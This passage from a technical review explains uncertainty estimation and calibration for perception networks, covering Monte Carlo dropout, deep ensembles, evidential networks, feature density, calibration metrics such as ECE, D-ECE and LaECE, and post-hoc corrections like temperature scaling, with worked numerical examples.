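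As with distances, the loss is lowest when the stated spread matches the errors. If the headings are always off by 10°, the loss is −1.62 at $\kappa$ = 5, −0.53 at $\kappa$ = 200 and −2.16 at $\kappa$ = 33, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 10°.

The von Mises curve has only one peak, so it fits poorly when a detector sometimes confuses the front of a car with the back. Suppose 90% of headings are off by 10° and the other 10% are off by a further half turn. The best single $\kappa$ drops to about 2.7, a spread of roughly 35°, which fits neither kind of error. Adding a separate probability that the car faces the other way describes these errors better.

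### Monte Carlo dropout

Epistemic uncertainty exists because many different settings of the weights $W$ would fit the training data about equally well. Those networks should agree on ordinary pedestrians and may disagree on a motorised tricycle. Bayesian statistics combines them by averaging over all possible weights:

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, W)\, p(W \mid D)\, dW.$$

The posterior $p(W \mid D)$ is the probability of each setting of the weights $W$ given the training data $D$. Averaging predictions over the posterior requires an integral that nobody can compute exactly for a network with millions of weights, so practical methods average the predictions from a small number of sampled weight settings.

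Dropout sets a random share of a network's units to zero at each training step to reduce overfitting, and is normally turned off after training. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, left it on. Their method runs the same image through the network $T$ times with different units missing, averages the outputs, and uses their spread as the epistemic uncertainty. They proved that training with dropout approximately fits a distribution over weights to the posterior of a deep Gaussian process, a probability model over functions. In one test, they trained networks on atmospheric carbon dioxide readings and asked for a value far outside the training period. The ordinary network gave an absurd value with no indication of uncertainty, while the network with dropout left on also gave an absurd value but with a wide spread.

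Kendall and Gal combined dropout with a variance head. If pass $t$ gives a mean $\mu_t$ and a variance $\sigma_t^2$, and $\bar\mu$ is the average of the means, the total variance is

$$\text{Var}(y) \approx \frac{1}{T}\sum_t \sigma_t^2 + \frac{1}{T}\sum_t (\mu_t - \bar\mu)^2.$$

The first term is the aleatoric part and the second is the epistemic part. Suppose five passes place a van at 19.6, 19.9, 20.0, 20.1 and 20.4 m, each with a standard deviation of 0.5 m. The total variance is 0.25 + 0.068 = 0.318 m², which gives a standard deviation of 0.56 m. For an odd-looking vehicle, the passes might give 15, 18, 20, 22 and 25 m, each again with a standard deviation of 0.5 m. The total variance is 0.25 + 11.6 = 11.85 m², which gives a standard deviation of 3.4 m, and nearly all of that variance comes from differences between the passes.

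Kendall and Gal trained the combined network on a quarter, a half and all of Make3D. The epistemic variance fell from 7.73 to 4.38 and then 2.78, while the aleatoric variance stayed near 0.5. On the unfamiliar indoor scenes, the epistemic variance of the fully trained network rose to 4.87, which is still below the 7.73 that the quarter-trained network produced on familiar scenes. An alarm threshold set for one network would therefore not suit another, even with the same design.

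Feng and colleagues report that 10 to 50 passes are typical. Gal and Ghahramani expected the passes to run in parallel without extra delay, but Kendall and Gal found that memory limits often prevented this. Their network took 150 ms per image for one pass, and 50 passes often took 50 times as long, or 7.5 seconds. Designs that use dropout only in their last few layers need less computation, because the earlier layers run only once.

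The Bayesian interpretation of dropout is also disputed. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues point out that any sensible approximation to the posterior must depend on the training data, but engineers often fix the dropout rate in advance. A higher rate makes the passes disagree more, regardless of the data. The researchers find it more plausible to interpret the passes as an ensemble of networks that share weights.

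### Deep ensembles

That view led them to train the ensemble directly. A deep ensemble is a set of networks with the same design, each trained from different random initial weights and with the training images in a different order. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues recommend five networks. Each network outputs class probabilities, or a mean and a variance, and the ensemble averages these in the same way as the outputs of dropout passes.

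They found that giving each network its own random resample of the data made the results worse. A standard resample contains only about 63% of the distinct images, and deep networks benefit from more data. Random starting weights and shuffled image order were enough for good results. They also showed on a small artificial dataset that the spread among networks trained without variance heads is a poor substitute for the full method, because it omits the noise in the data.

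Ensembles are only loosely Bayesian. *Bayesian Deep Neural Networks for Supervised Learning of Single-View Depth* (2021) explains that the members settle in different local optima (solutions reached in training) and are not samples from the posterior. This may be an advantage, because separately trained networks can differ substantially, while dropout passes are variations on one trained network. Gillis and Trappenberg's survey associates that variety with the strongest uncertainty estimates and calls deep ensembles the gold standard.

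Five networks need five times the training, memory and computation of one. Some versions reduce this by sharing most of the network and duplicating only the last layer, or by saving several copies during a single training run. In all versions, the members learn from the same data, so they can make the same mistake. If every training image of a person in a wheelchair is labeled "cyclist", all five networks will probably output "cyclist" with high confidence, and because they agree, the estimated epistemic uncertainty will be low.

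### Separating noise from disagreement

For class probabilities, the usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, $H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$. A yes-or-no answer has an entropy of 1 bit at 50% and 0 bits at 0% or 100%. With $M$ networks or dropout passes that output $p_1, \dots, p_M$, the entropy of their average $\bar p$ splits into two parts:

$$H(\bar p) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m H(p_m) + I.$$

The average entropy of the members' predictions is the aleatoric part. The remainder $I$, the mutual information, is the epistemic part and is zero when all the members agree.

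Suppose five networks each give a grey smear in fog a 50% chance of being a pedestrian. The total uncertainty is 1 bit, all of it aleatoric. For an unfamiliar vehicle in clear air, the same networks output 95%, 90%, 50%, 10% and 5%. The average is still 50% and the total still 1 bit, but the networks' individual entropies average 0.50 bits, which leaves 0.50 bits of epistemic uncertainty. A system that passes on only the 50% average loses the distinction between the two cases.

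The formula does not separate the two kinds of uncertainty cleanly. In the second case, the half bit of "aleatoric" uncertainty is an average over five networks that contradict each other, so most of them must be wrong about how ambiguous the image is. Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, note that other researchers have questioned whether the two parts should add up to the total. Measurements also show some overlap. When Kendall and Gal trained networks to model only one kind each, the two kinds ranked the pixels in much the same order.

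### Matching boxes across runs

Averaging is easy when every run outputs a value for the same pixel or grid cell. Object detectors output lists of boxes that can vary in length and order between runs, so the software has to match boxes for the same object before computing a mean or variance.

A common rule matches two boxes if their intersection over union, the shared area divided by the total area they cover, is at least 0.5. Two boxes 40 pixels wide and equally tall still match after a sideways shift of up to about 13 pixels. A shift of 20 pixels gives 20/60 = 0.33, so they count as two objects. The rule therefore excludes the largest disagreements from the variance, and the reported uncertainty can be too small when the runs differ most. In a crowd, the rule may instead match boxes around two neighbouring pedestrians, and the distance between them then inflates the reported uncertainty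 about one person.

Averaging scores across runs also requires deciding how to count the runs that miss an object. If three of five runs find a pedestrian with a score of 0.9, the average is 0.9 over those three runs, but 0.54 if the other two count as zero. The second figure is usually the more sensible estimate of the probability that someone is there. Detectors that score a fixed set of candidate positions can average the scores at each position before they remove duplicate boxes. This avoids much of the work of matching boxes across runs, but the box predicted at a position between two people may fit one of them in one run and the other in the next.

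### Evidential networks

Evidential networks aim to provide both kinds of uncertainty in a single pass. The version for classification, which Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir introduced in 2018, outputs a distribution over the class probabilities themselves. For each of $K$ classes, the network outputs a non-negative number $e_k$, called the evidence. The numbers $\alpha_k = e_k + 1$ define a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over lists of probabilities that add up to 1. With $S = \sum_k \alpha_k$, the predicted probability and the "vacuity", or lack of evidence, are

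$$\hat p_k = \frac{\alpha_k}{S}, \qquad u = \frac{K}{S}.$$

With two classes, "pedestrian" and "no pedestrian", and no evidence for either, both probabilities are 50% and the vacuity is 2/2 = 1. With evidence of 49 for each, the probabilities are still 50%, but the vacuity is 2/100 = 0.02. The network is meant to give the first output for the tricycle and the second for the grey smear in fog.

The main term of the training loss falls as evidence for the correct class grows, and a second term pushes evidence for the wrong classes towards zero. In a common version with two classes, the main term equals $1/(e+1)$ if the network gives evidence $e$ to the correct class and none to the other, so it is 0.5 for $e = 1$, 0.1 for $e = 9$ and 0.01 for $e = 99$. Training on a single labelled image can therefore push the evidence up without limit, so the evidence is not a count of similar training images.

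The core objection to evidential networks is that their measure of epistemic uncertainty may not shrink as the training set grows, as a sound measure should. In *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024) worked out what the best possible network would output under a wide class of evidential losses. For several of them, the total evidence equals $1/\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is a setting that engineers choose before training. With $\lambda$ = 0.01 and a true pedestrian probability of 70%, the ideal evidence is 70 for "pedestrian" and 30 for "not pedestrian", which gives a vacuity of 2/102, or about 2%. This vacuity is the same after a thousand training images as after a million. It is also the same for every image from the training distribution, because only the division of the 100 units between the classes changes.

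Jürgens and colleagues compared evidential outputs with how much a network's predictions would vary if it were retrained on fresh datasets of the same size. They concluded that evidential methods do not reproduce this variation faithfully in classification, regression or count prediction. *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (2025) proves that an evidential network's training signal vanishes where the evidence is zero, so the network stops learning from the examples on which it most needs correction.

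Defenders mostly accept the mathematics and argue that vacuity is still useful. Meinert, Gawlikowski and Lavin (2022), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Evidential Regression*, call the version for continuous quantities a heuristic rather than exact uncertainty quantification. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026), which applies an evidential method to clicks on search results, acknowledges that its training does not converge to the right distribution. The method relies on early stopping and an extra term that rewards spread to keep the output from collapsing to a single point.

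Real networks do not reach the theoretical optimum, and their evidence often drops on unfamiliar input, so Shen and colleagues regard them as detectors of unfamiliar input rather than measures of uncertainty. That is enough for some purposes. Jürgens and colleagues point out that choosing which images to label next requires only a ranking. But a planner that weighs the disadvantages of braking against the risk of a collision needs a number with a definite meaning, which vacuity lacks. Shen and colleagues propose training several networks on resampled data, then training a single evidential network to imitate their spread. This ties the uncertainty to the amount of data again but gives up much of the saving in training computation.

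### Vacuity in an anti-drone system

To be useful for ranking errors, vacuity should at least rank them better than the scores a detector already produces. Golovchits, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) tested this on drone detectors in *Evidential Deep Learning for Multi-Modal Anti-UAV Detection*. Their main detection test used two linked detectors to process colour and infrared video, in which the drones had a median area of only about 40 pixels. They replaced the detectors' usual outputs with evidential ones and retrained the detectors. They combined the two either by averaging the probabilities or with Dempster–Shafer fusion, which gives more weight to the sensor with more evidence.

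They measured the probability that a randomly chosen wrong detection has higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen correct one. A value of 1 is a perfect ranking, and 0.5 is no better than chance. They compared vacuity with one minus the ordinary detection score.

| Detections ranked | Averaging: vacuity | Averaging: score | Dempster–Shafer: vacuity | Dempster–Shafer: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
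| All detections | 0.960 | 0.957 | 0.972 | 0.959 |
| Score of at least 0.3 | 0.819 | 0.868 | 0.818 | 0.868 |
| Isolated crops | 0.714 | not reported | 0.605 | not reported |

The plain score does as well as vacuity's 0.960. Both figures are high because the list includes every detection with a score above 0.001. About 85% of these are errors, most of them faint responses that are easy to reject. Suppose a list has 15 correct detections and 85 errors, and 80 of the errors are obvious. A signal that ranks the obvious errors perfectly and the other five at random still gets (80 + 2.5)/85 = 0.97. Among detections with a score of at least 0.3, which the tracker would use, vacuity's figure drops to 0.819 and the score's to 0.868. The confidence intervals overlap, so vacuity may not be worse than the score, but there is no sign that it is better.

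The drop to 0.714 comes instead from how the objects were presented to the network. Golovchits and colleagues cut out a patch around each detection, with a margin of half the box size, enlarged it to 640 × 640 pixels and ran it through the same network without retraining. The patches came from a random 15% of the test images and included the faint detections, so removing easy errors cannot explain the drop. A patch no longer shows the sky or trees around the object, and a drone about 6 pixels across becomes a blur nearly 70 times as wide.

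If vacuity measured how much evidence the network has about the object itself, much of the ranking should survive this change. The fall indicates that the high figure depended heavily on the surroundings, the size at which drones appeared in training, or both. The experiment does not separate these two causes, and extreme enlargement would confuse most detectors. The result therefore suggests that a vacuity score that works on whole images may not work on crops, but it is weaker evidence about how vacuity behaves on ordinary images.

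The other experiments also suggest caution about evidential outputs. In a test that classified short clips as drone or no drone from video, sound and radio signals, evidential outputs raised accuracy from 92.4% to 97.2%. But the entropy of the predicted probabilities scored 0.942 at ranking the errors, compared with 0.880 for vacuity. Dempster–Shafer fusion reached 97.5% accuracy, but its difference from averaging could easily be due to chance. In a thermal-video test, the evidential detector did not improve tracking, and the number of frames with a box but no drone rose from 80 to 290.

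Evidential scores can also make a system that uses fixed thresholds fail. When Golovchits and colleagues added evidential outputs to the colour-and-infrared system but kept its original method of combining the sensors, the main tracking score fell from 64.28 to 0.02. The detector still found many drones, but almost none of its detections passed the tracker's thresholds. Golovchits and colleagues suspect that evidential scores lie closer to 50% than the old ones did, although their other evidential versions used the same kind of score without a similar drop in performance.

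### Feature density

Feature-density methods measure how close an input is to the training data. The last layers of a network convert an image into a list of numbers, called features, from which the network computes the class scores. After training, engineers fit a distribution to the features of all the training images, often one normal distribution per class. The software then computes the density of that distribution at a new image's features. A low density means that the training data contained few images like the new one.

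Suppose there are only two features. Pedestrians cluster around (0, 0) and cyclists around (4, 0), with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, and both are equally common. An image at (2, 0) is halfway between the clusters, so the class probabilities are 50% each. Its density is about 27% of the density at the centre of the pedestrian cluster, so the input is ambiguous but familiar. An image at (−8, 0) is far from both clusters, but it is so much closer to the pedestrians that their probability is almost exactly 100%. Its density is only $e^{-32}$ of the central value, about one part in 10¹⁴, yet the class probabilities alone would make it seem the more trustworthy of the two images.

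The method needs only one pass and a small calculation, and it can often use an existing network. Gillis and Trappenberg place several methods in this family, including Deep Deterministic Uncertainty (DDU), in the top tier for detecting unfamiliar input, with much less computation than ensembles. DDU fits a density to the features, while the related method DUQ measures the distance to the centre of each class.

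The main failure is feature collapse. Training rewards a network for separating the known classes and lets it discard everything else. If wheels and a seated rider are enough to identify a cyclist, the network may place a motorised tricycle inside the cyclist cluster, where the density is high. Several methods limit how much each layer can stretch or shrink differences between images, so that clearly different images keep different features.

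Density also isn't the probability that the answer is wrong. The ambiguous image in the example is familiar, and a strange image may still get the right label. A system therefore has to combine density with the class probabilities. Posterior networks, a later kind of evidential network, do this by making the evidence for a class proportional to the density of its features. Shen and colleagues explain that this design was meant to prevent the evidence from taking arbitrary values far from the training data.

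### What later comparisons found

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues reported in their original tests that ensembles matched or clearly beat Monte Carlo dropout. Later surveys have mostly ranked ensembles highest, but the ranking depends on the purpose. *A Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification Techniques in Deep Learning* (Bench, Pfeffer and colleagues, 2025) compared eight techniques, including dropout, ensembles and conformal prediction, for detecting an irregular heartbeat and estimating blood pressure from optical pulse sensor signals. The best technique depended on the task, the measure of quality, and how the researchers expressed the uncertainty, for example as a variance or an interval. Some problems appeared in smaller groups of cases but not in averages over the whole test set.

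These signals are much simpler than camera images, so the ranking of methods may not carry over to driving. The ranking there probably still depends on the measure, since a method can rank errors well and still give badly calibrated probabilities. In the drone-clip test, evidential averaging ranked errors well by entropy, but its average calibration error was 0.254, compared with 0.057 for the ordinary system after temperature scaling.

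### Depth from a moving camera

Robots often estimate depth with a single camera, because depth sensors add weight and use power. *UfM* (Sudhakar, Karaman and Sze, 2026) uses the robot's motion to avoid the extra computation of an ensemble. As the camera moves, it records the same chair from many positions, and correct depth estimates would place the chair at the same point in the room each time. If three views place it 2.0, 2.3 and 2.6 m from a fixed point, the standard deviation is 0.3 m, even though the network ran only once per image.

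Their method groups the predicted points into a few hundred three-dimensional normal distributions, each covering a region such as part of a wall. For each new image, it finds the stored regions that should appear in the same place, measures how far the new predictions lie from them, and converts these distances into an uncertainty for every pixel. An earlier version stored individual points, which could take more than 100 MB for one room. Grouping the points saves memory and reveals errors that affect a whole region.

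Sudhakar and colleagues tested the method on 100 indoor video sequences that differed from the training data. Combined with a variance head, it had 24–28% lower calibration error than an ensemble and used 3% of the energy and 0.02% of the memory. It processes 30 small images a second on a miniature robot's processor.

Agreement between views can mislead in the same way as agreement between networks. If the network places a glass door at the distance of the wall behind it in every view, the views agree and the estimated uncertainty is low. The method also requires the camera's motion as an input and assumes the scene stays still. A walking pedestrian violates that assumption, so the predicted positions change from view to view even when each one is correct.

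## Measuring and correcting calibration

None of the methods in the previous section guarantees that events given a 70% probability happen 70% of the time. Engineers therefore compare the stated probabilities with outcomes on labelled data that the network did not train on. If they find a consistent error, they can often correct it without retraining the network.

### Reliability diagrams and ECE

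Measuring calibration requires recording the model's confidence in each answer and whether the answer was right. Engineers sort the answers into bins of similar confidence, such as 0.5 to 0.6 and 0.6 to 0.7, and compute the average confidence and the accuracy in each bin. A reliability diagram plots each bin's accuracy against its average confidence. The points for a calibrated model lie on the diagonal, points below it show overconfidence, and points above it show underconfidence.

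The expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number, the average distance from the diagonal weighted by the number of answers in each bin. With $N$ answers in total and bins $B_1, B_2, \dots$,

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_n \frac{|B_n|}{N}\, \big|\text{accuracy}(B_n) - \text{confidence}(B_n)\big|.$$

Suppose a pedestrian detector reports 100 detections with confidence 0.9, of which 75 are right, and 50 with confidence 0.6, of which 35 are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.15 and 0.10, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is (100/150) × 0.15 + (50/150) × 0.10 = 0.133. The reliability diagram also shows the direction of the errors, which the ECE omits. The detector is overconfident at 0.9 and underconfident at 0.6.

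Missed objects don't change such a figure because they have no confidence scores and so can't be assigned to a bin, as Küppers, Kronenberger and colleagues (2020) explain in *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection*.

### Proper scores

The ECE also does not penalise a constant forecast like the one described earlier. Reporting 0.733 for all 150 detections would give an ECE of zero, because 110 of them are right. A proper score avoids this problem because its expected value is best when the forecaster reports the true probability. The two most common proper scores are the Brier score and the negative log-likelihood, both averaged over all cases.

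To see why misreporting does not help, let the true probability be $q$ and the reported one $p$. The expected Brier score is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

The last term does not depend on the report, and the first is zero only at $p = q$. If the true probability is 0.7, reporting 0.7 gives an expected score of 0.21 and reporting 0.9 gives 0.25. The expected log-likelihood loss, $-q\log p - (1-q)\log(1-p)$, is also smallest at $p = q$, with values of 0.61 and 0.76 for the same two reports. These are expected values, so a misreport can still get a lower score by chance on a small test set.

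The Brier score and the log-likelihood loss differ most for extreme probabilities. Predicting an outcome with certainty when its true probability is 0.7 gives an expected Brier score of 0.30 but an infinite expected log-likelihood loss. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026) chose the Brier score for this reason in *CalArena*, which compares correction methods in nearly 2,000 experiments on tabular and image data.

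A proper score also depends on resolution, so a lower Brier score does not prove that one detector is better calibrated than another. Berta and colleagues point out that this ambiguity disappears when we compare a single model before and after correction. A correction can't add resolution, so any fall in the expected score must come from better calibration. Any resolution it loses raises the score. In the example, changing 0.9 to 0.75 and 0.6 to 0.70 lowers the Brier score from 0.213 to 0.195.

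### D-ECE and LaECE

For a detector that outputs boxes, engineers first have to define a correct answer. The usual rule requires the right label and an intersection over union (IoU) with a real object of at least 0.5. The share of reported detections that pass is the precision, and the detection expected calibration error (D-ECE) compares it with the confidence:

$$\text{D-ECE} = \sum_j \frac{|D_j|}{|D|}\, \big|\bar p_j - \text{precision}(j)\big|,$$

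where $D_j$ is the set of detections in bin $j$ and $\bar p_j$ their average confidence. Küppers and colleagues introduced the measure with extra bins for the position and size of the box, but most later studies bin by confidence alone.

D-ECE treats a box with an IoU of 0.51 the same as one with 0.95. Oksuz, Joy and Dokania (2023), in *Towards Building Self-Aware Object Detectors via Reliable Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration*, proposed the localisation-aware version, LaECE, which also takes the fit of the box into account. For each class $c$ it is

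$$\text{LaECE}^c = \sum_j \frac{|D^c_j|}{|D^c|}\, \big|\bar p^c_j - \text{precision}^c(j) \times \overline{\text{IoU}}^c(j)\big|,$$

where $\overline{\text{IoU}}^c(j)$ is the average IoU of the correct detections in the bin. The final figure is the average over classes, so common classes do not dominate it. Suppose 40 cyclist detections have a confidence of 0.8, and 32 of them are correct with an average IoU of 0.75. Precision is 0.8, so this bin adds nothing to the D-ECE. The target for LaECE is 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6, which leaves a gap of 0.2.

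Kuzucu, Oksuz and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of Object Detectors*, removed the IoU cut-off of 0.5. In their example, the predicted box for a car has an IoU of 0.48. The target confidence for that box is zero under LaECE, as if the detector had found nothing, but 0.48 under their version, LaECE₀. They also defined LaACE₀, which compares each detection's confidence with its IoU, without bins.

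A confidence calibrated under LaECE or LaECE₀ is not the probability of an event. A score of 0.6 could mean that a pedestrian is certainly there but the box fits loosely, or that the box fits perfectly but has a 40% chance of being empty. A planner would treat these cases very differently. If it needs the probability that an object exists, D-ECE is the more relevant measure, and the uncertainty of the box must be measured separately.

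Overlap is also a poor test of correctness for tiny objects. Zhang and Su (2026), in *Correctness Metric Matters*, studied people in infrared drone images, where the smallest boxes are about 4 × 12 pixels. If a predicted box of that size is off by two pixels horizontally and one vertically, its IoU is 0.30. A 32 × 96 box with the same shift has an IoU of 0.87. They replaced IoU with a similarity that depends on the distance in pixels and gives 0.87 in both cases. Of the matched detections that failed the IoU test, 83.8% passed the new one. But the new test is lenient. With their settings, a box of the right size passes even if it is nearly 11 pixels off, more than twice the width of the smallest people. That may be acceptable for a search-and-rescue alert, though not for steering around someone.

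### Miscalibration area

Box coordinates have standard deviations instead of confidences, so the test is whether intervals hold the truth as often as they should. If the errors are normally distributed, the interval $\mu \pm \sigma$ should contain the true value 68% of the time and $\mu \pm 1.96\sigma$ should contain it 95% of the time. Let $\hat\pi(p)$ be the share of true values that fall inside the interval meant to hold a share $p$. The miscalibration area is

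$$\text{MCA} = \int_0^1 |\hat\pi(p) - p|\, dp.$$

If a detector predicts a standard deviation of 0.5 m for the distance to a van, but its errors have a standard deviation of 1 m, the 68% interval contains the true distance only 38% of the time and the 95% interval 67% of the time. The area between the calibration curve and the diagonal is then 0.205. The largest possible area is 0.5, which occurs when the intervals never contain the true distance or always do.

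Beemelmanns and colleagues measured the area for their two detectors of three-dimensional boxes, one using cameras and the other lidar. For position, the raw variances had areas of 4.4% and 4.7%, which fell to 1.7% and 1.5% after the researchers divided each variance by a constant chosen separately for each class and quantity. For heading, the same correction reduced the areas from 11.4% and 14.6% to 8.1% and 6.0%. On the camera detector, the area for position was 28.9% when they used the spread between the boxes of six separately trained networks as the variance. They attribute the poor results of this ensemble to crowded scenes, in which the software grouped boxes from neighbouring objects.

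A small area does not show that the variances distinguish easy objects from hard ones. On the camera detector, a simple formula that used only the object's class and distance had an area of 2.4% for position, better than the network's raw variances.

### Bins and small samples

The number of bins can change the ECE as much as a real difference between models does. If one wide bin held all 150 detections in the first example, the average confidence would be 0.8 and the accuracy 0.733. The ECE would be 0.067, half the earlier figure, because the errors of the overconfident and underconfident groups partly cancel.

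Using more bins does not necessarily make the estimate of calibration error more accurate. Kuzucu and colleagues computed LaECE₀ for Deformable DETR, a detector that many calibration studies use, and repeatedly doubled the number of bins from 25 to 12,800. The error rose from 12.7 percentage points towards 27.1, the value with one detection per bin. When outcomes are simply right or wrong, using one detection per bin can give even a perfectly calibrated model a large error. For example, a detection with a calibrated confidence of 0.7 has a 70% chance of being right, which leaves a gap of 0.3 between confidence and outcome, and a 30% chance of being wrong, which leaves a gap of 0.7. The average gap is therefore 0.42.

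Bins with few detections have a milder form of the same problem. If a bin holds 25 detections, each with a true probability of 0.8, the observed precision will typically differ from 0.8 by about 0.06 by chance. With 2,500 detections, it will typically differ by about 0.006. A model tested on a small dataset can therefore look miscalibrated when it is not, and differences of a percentage point or two between models may be due to chance.

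Küppers and colleagues ran into this limit when they binned by confidence, horizontal and vertical position, width and height at once. Dividing each variable into five intervals gave 3,125 bins, and they had to ignore those with fewer than eight detections. They also averaged every test over 20 random splits of the data, which reduces the influence of any single split. Another option is to drop fixed bins and estimate the precision near each confidence from a weighted average of similar detections. *Beyond Classification* (2023) found such an estimator about as accurate as binning, and a few thousand detections were enough in its synthetic tests.

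### Errors that cancel

Errors can also cancel between classes that share a confidence, as in Gupta and Ramdas's example, but averaging the per-class errors reveals them. Suppose a detector reports 900 cars and 100 cyclists, all with confidence 0.8, and is right for 82% of the cars and 62% of the cyclists. It is right 800 times out of 1,000, so the pooled error is zero. The per-class errors are 0.02 and 0.18, which average 0.10.

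The same can happen between parts of the image. Küppers and colleagues constructed a detector whose confidence and precision both fall towards the edges, but at different rates. A standard correction reduced its ECE to 1.1%, but its D-ECE, which they computed with bins for position, was still 8.7%. A correction that also used position gave a higher ECE, 2.2%, but a D-ECE of only 3.3%. Someone who looked only at the ECE would have picked the worse correction. Errors at the edges matter for a car because a pedestrian stepping off the pavement often first appears there.

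A real detector, SSD, showed a similar effect when calibration error was measured across box sizes. Corrections that used only the confidence barely changed the error, from 11.4% to 10.7%. Corrections that also used the box's width and height reduced it to as little as 4.7%.

### The score threshold

Detectors produce many low-confidence detections, and engineers discard those with a score below some threshold. The calibration error depends heavily on that threshold. If the detector in the first example also reported 150 boxes with a confidence of zero, all of them wrong, these would count as perfectly calibrated and halve the ECE to 0.067. Oksuz and colleagues added one-pixel dummy boxes with zero confidence to two detectors' outputs, and LaECE fell although the detectors had not changed. Detectors also produce surplus boxes without added dummies. One of their detectors output 86 boxes per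 image on COCO, the collection of everyday photographs, which average about seven objects per image.

Even when every detector uses the same confidence threshold, their ranking by D-ECE can depend on its value. Most studies measured D-ECE on detections above 0.3, but Kuzucu and colleagues compared five detectors and found that the one with the worst D-ECE at 0.3 had the best at 0.7. Choosing the threshold that minimises calibration error is no better. Park, Sobolewski and Azizan (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Detection Transformers*, found that this favours discarding nearly all the predictions.

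Kuzucu and colleagues instead choose a threshold for each detector and class on the calibration set, using an accuracy measure that counts false alarms, missed objects and badly placed boxes:

$$\text{LRP} = \frac{N_\text{false} + N_\text{missed} + \sum (1 - \text{IoU})}{N_\text{false} + N_\text{missed} + N_\text{correct}}.$$

This version has no IoU cut-off, and the sum runs over the correct detections. With 80 correct detections at an average IoU of 0.8, 20 missed objects and 10 false alarms, the LRP is (10 + 20 + 16)/110 = 0.42. Setting the confidence threshold too high adds missed objects and setting it too low adds false alarms, so the best threshold lies in between.

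Park and colleagues include missed objects in their calibration measure. For every real object, they average the class probabilities of the predictions that overlap it and compute a Brier score against the true class. An object without any overlapping prediction scores 1.0. Across six detectors, the measure correlated strongly with D-ECE when the researchers computed both using only the predictions that best matched the real objects. But the average covers only real objects, so a false alarm on empty road doesn't affect the score, and a detector would do well by reporting every box with full confidence. The measure is useful for finding a threshold that drops too many objects, but it can't replace a check of how often the reported boxes are right.

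### Special training or later correction

Engineers can reduce a detector's calibration error by retraining it with an extra loss term that penalises the error, or by correcting its scores afterwards without changing the network, which is called post-hoc calibration. For several years, the evidence seemed to favour training with an extra loss. For example, *Cal-DETR* (2023) reported lower calibration errors than both the post-hoc method and the other training losses in its comparison.

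Kuzucu and colleagues found that these comparisons had put post-hoc correction at a disadvantage by testing detectors on COCO but fitting the corrections on a different image collection, Objects365. When they did the same, isotonic regression, a correction explained below, raised the D-ECE of Deformable DETR from 12.8 to 14.2 points. When they fitted it on COCO images, the error was 1.3, compared with 8.7 for *Cal-DETR*.

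They also found that earlier studies had trained the ordinary detectors too little. Those studies trained Deformable DETR on Cityscapes, which has about 3,000 street images, for as many passes as on COCO, which is about 40 times as large. Under that schedule, *Cal-DETR* had a lower D-ECE than the ordinary detector, 8.4 against 13.8. With four times as many passes and larger images, the ordinary detector had the lower D-ECE, 2.9 against 4.0, and was slightly more accurate.

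The main comparison used half of COCO's 5,000 validation images to fit the corrections and the other half to test them. The table gives errors in percentage points for detections scoring above 0.3, along with average precision (AP), an accuracy measure for which higher is better.

| Detector | D-ECE | LaECE | AP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deformable DETR, uncorrected | 12.8 | 13.2 | 44.1 |
| Cal-DETR, special training | 8.7 | 12.9 | 44.4 |
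| Platt scaling, fitted for D-ECE | 0.9 | 16.3 | 44.1 |
| Platt scaling, fitted for LaECE | 11.0 | 11.5 | 44.1 |
| Isotonic regression, fitted for D-ECE | 1.3 | 15.7 | 44.1 |
| Isotonic regression, fitted for LaECE | 10.2 | 8.9 | 43.7 |

The best correction for each measure beats special training by a wide margin on D-ECE and by 4 points on LaECE. But fitting a correction for one measure does little to improve the other, and fitting it for D-ECE makes LaECE worse than using no correction. Engineers therefore have to decide what the confidence should mean before they fit a correction.

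Post-hoc correction also worked on 14 detectors of very different designs. Isotonic regression reduced their LaECE₀ from between 10.6 and 34.4 to between 6.7 and 8.9, and changed their LRP by no more than 0.1 points. The improvement was smaller where there was less to correct. On Cityscapes, isotonic regression reduced the well-trained detector's D-ECE from 3.2 to 1.5, a modest difference on only 250 test images. Gains were also smaller when measured with LaACE₀, which has no bins. On COCO, it was 24.6 for *Cal-DETR* and 23.1 after isotonic regression.

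Beemelmanns and colleagues later found the same pattern in three-dimensional detection. On their camera detector, the D-ECE was 8.6 without correction, 9.3 and 9.6 with two special training methods, and 3.0 after isotonic regression for each class. On lidar, correction reduced it from 15.5 to 1.9. These results are stronger evidence for post-hoc correction than against special training in general, because both training methods were designed for two-dimensional images, and one relies on IoU, which falls off much faster in three dimensions.

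Zhang and Su provide some evidence that training still matters for calibration. On the drone images, a training loss that judged correctness by IoU gave worse calibration than training with no calibration loss. Their distance-based target produced a lower error than the IoU target, and adding isotonic regression reduced the error further. A wrong definition of correctness affects what the network learns, and rescaling the scores afterwards may not undo that.

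### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling is the simplest correction. It divides all the logits by one positive number $T$ before the softmax:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

Suppose a network outputs logits of 4, 1 and 0 for pedestrian, cyclist and empty road. At $T = 1$, the probabilities are 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02. At $T = 2$, the logits become 2, 0.5 and 0, and the probabilities are 0.74, 0.16 and 0.10. A $T$ above 1 reduces confidence, and a $T$ below 1 increases it.

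Engineers choose the $T$ with the lowest negative log-likelihood on the calibration set. If that set contained 100 images with these logits, of which 74 showed a pedestrian, 16 a cyclist and 10 an empty road, the average loss would be 0.95 at $T = 1$, 0.75 at $T = 2$ and 0.83 at $T = 4$. The best $T$ would be very close to 2. In a real calibration set the logits vary, and the same $T$ is used for all of them. If the software provides only probabilities, their logarithms can replace the logits, and in the tests by Berta and colleagues this was never significantly worse.

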